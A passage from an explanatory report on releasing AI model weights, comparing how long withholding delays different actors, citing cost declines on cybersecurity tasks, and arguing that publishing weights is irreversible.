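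### A delay and a permanent bar

The same act of withholding produces very different waits:

| Who wants the ability | What they need | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| A rival laboratory | Its own model | Weeks to months, and sometimes none |
| A state with a secret programme | Its own model or a stolen one | Unknown |
| A group that can rent a server | Open weights | 3 to 10 months |
| A person with a good home computer | Open weights for a small model | Up to a year |

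The last row is based on Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the leading models within a year. That finding is about general ability, and a particular skill may take longer. The ability may also be much cheaper by then. On cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out five months later.

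No single developer can make these delays permanent. OpenAI never released the main network of the original DALL-E, but better image generators have been available for free since 2022. A company can keep its own weights private indefinitely, but the ability stays scarce only if every other group that could build a similar model also declines to publish one.

A developer who is unsure whether a model is dangerous can wait a month and still publish it, but cannot take it back after publishing. AISI points out that once weights are public, people can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them where nobody can watch. The permanence of release is a reason to wait when the danger is serious and somebody is ready to use the time. It is a weaker reason when the only people who would use the time are volunteers who already have more reports than they can read.
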